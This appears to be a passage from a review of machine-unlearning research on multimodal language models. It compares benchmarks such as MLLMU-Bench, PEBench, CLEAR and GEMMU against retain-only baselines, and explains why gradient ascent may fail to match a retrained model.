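Models with similar scores can also differ internally. Of the 170 intact models in Khan and colleagues' study, 132 were closer than the original model to the retain-only model's accuracies, but 159 were farther from its internal activations on the forget questions. Larger updates tend to increase that distance whether or not they remove the forget data's influence, so the distance is an imperfect measure of how much influence remains.

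Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, give a theoretical reason for such differences. In their small network, a simple cue predicts the label in every example. A more complex cue also predicts it in the retained examples but predicts the wrong label in the forgotten ones, and over the full data the two effects cancel. The original model therefore learns only the simple cue, whereas a retrained model relies on the complex one, even if the forget set is tiny. Matching the retrained model requires learning something new as well as removing something old. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance, but in some cases it takes nearly as long as retraining from scratch. Researchers can also sometimes recover knowledge that no longer appears in a model's answers.

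### Rereading the earlier scores

The audits cast the most doubt on comparisons of forgetting on MLLMU-Bench. Differences of a few points between methods on that benchmark are weak evidence unless the same study reports results for a retain-only model. The measured loss of knowledge about retained invented people is uncertain for the same reason, but the loss of knowledge about celebrities is not, because the model knew about them before the experiment.

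PEBench clearly separates the original model from the retain-only model, because LLaVA named nearly all the invented people before unlearning and the retain-only model named none of those in the forget set. After unlearning, LLaVA could name almost none of the retained people, so it had lost knowledge it had learned. In *CLEAR*, the original and retain-only models scored only 0.16 apart on the forget set, which leaves little room to compare methods. But a model that can only repeat one word has clearly collapsed, whatever the gap between those two scores.

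GEMMU, which also tests unseen images, uses pretrained knowledge to avoid testing facts the model never learned, but it has no retrained model to show how far the forget score should fall. Plain ascent was fairly selective on ReMem's well-learned facts, which suggests that poor learning contributed to the equal losses of forgotten and retained knowledge on MLLMU-Bench. Poor learning is a less likely explanation on GEMMU, where plain ascent damaged retained concepts about as much as forgotten ones even though LLaVA and Qwen3-VL already knew much about the benchmark's people and landmarks.
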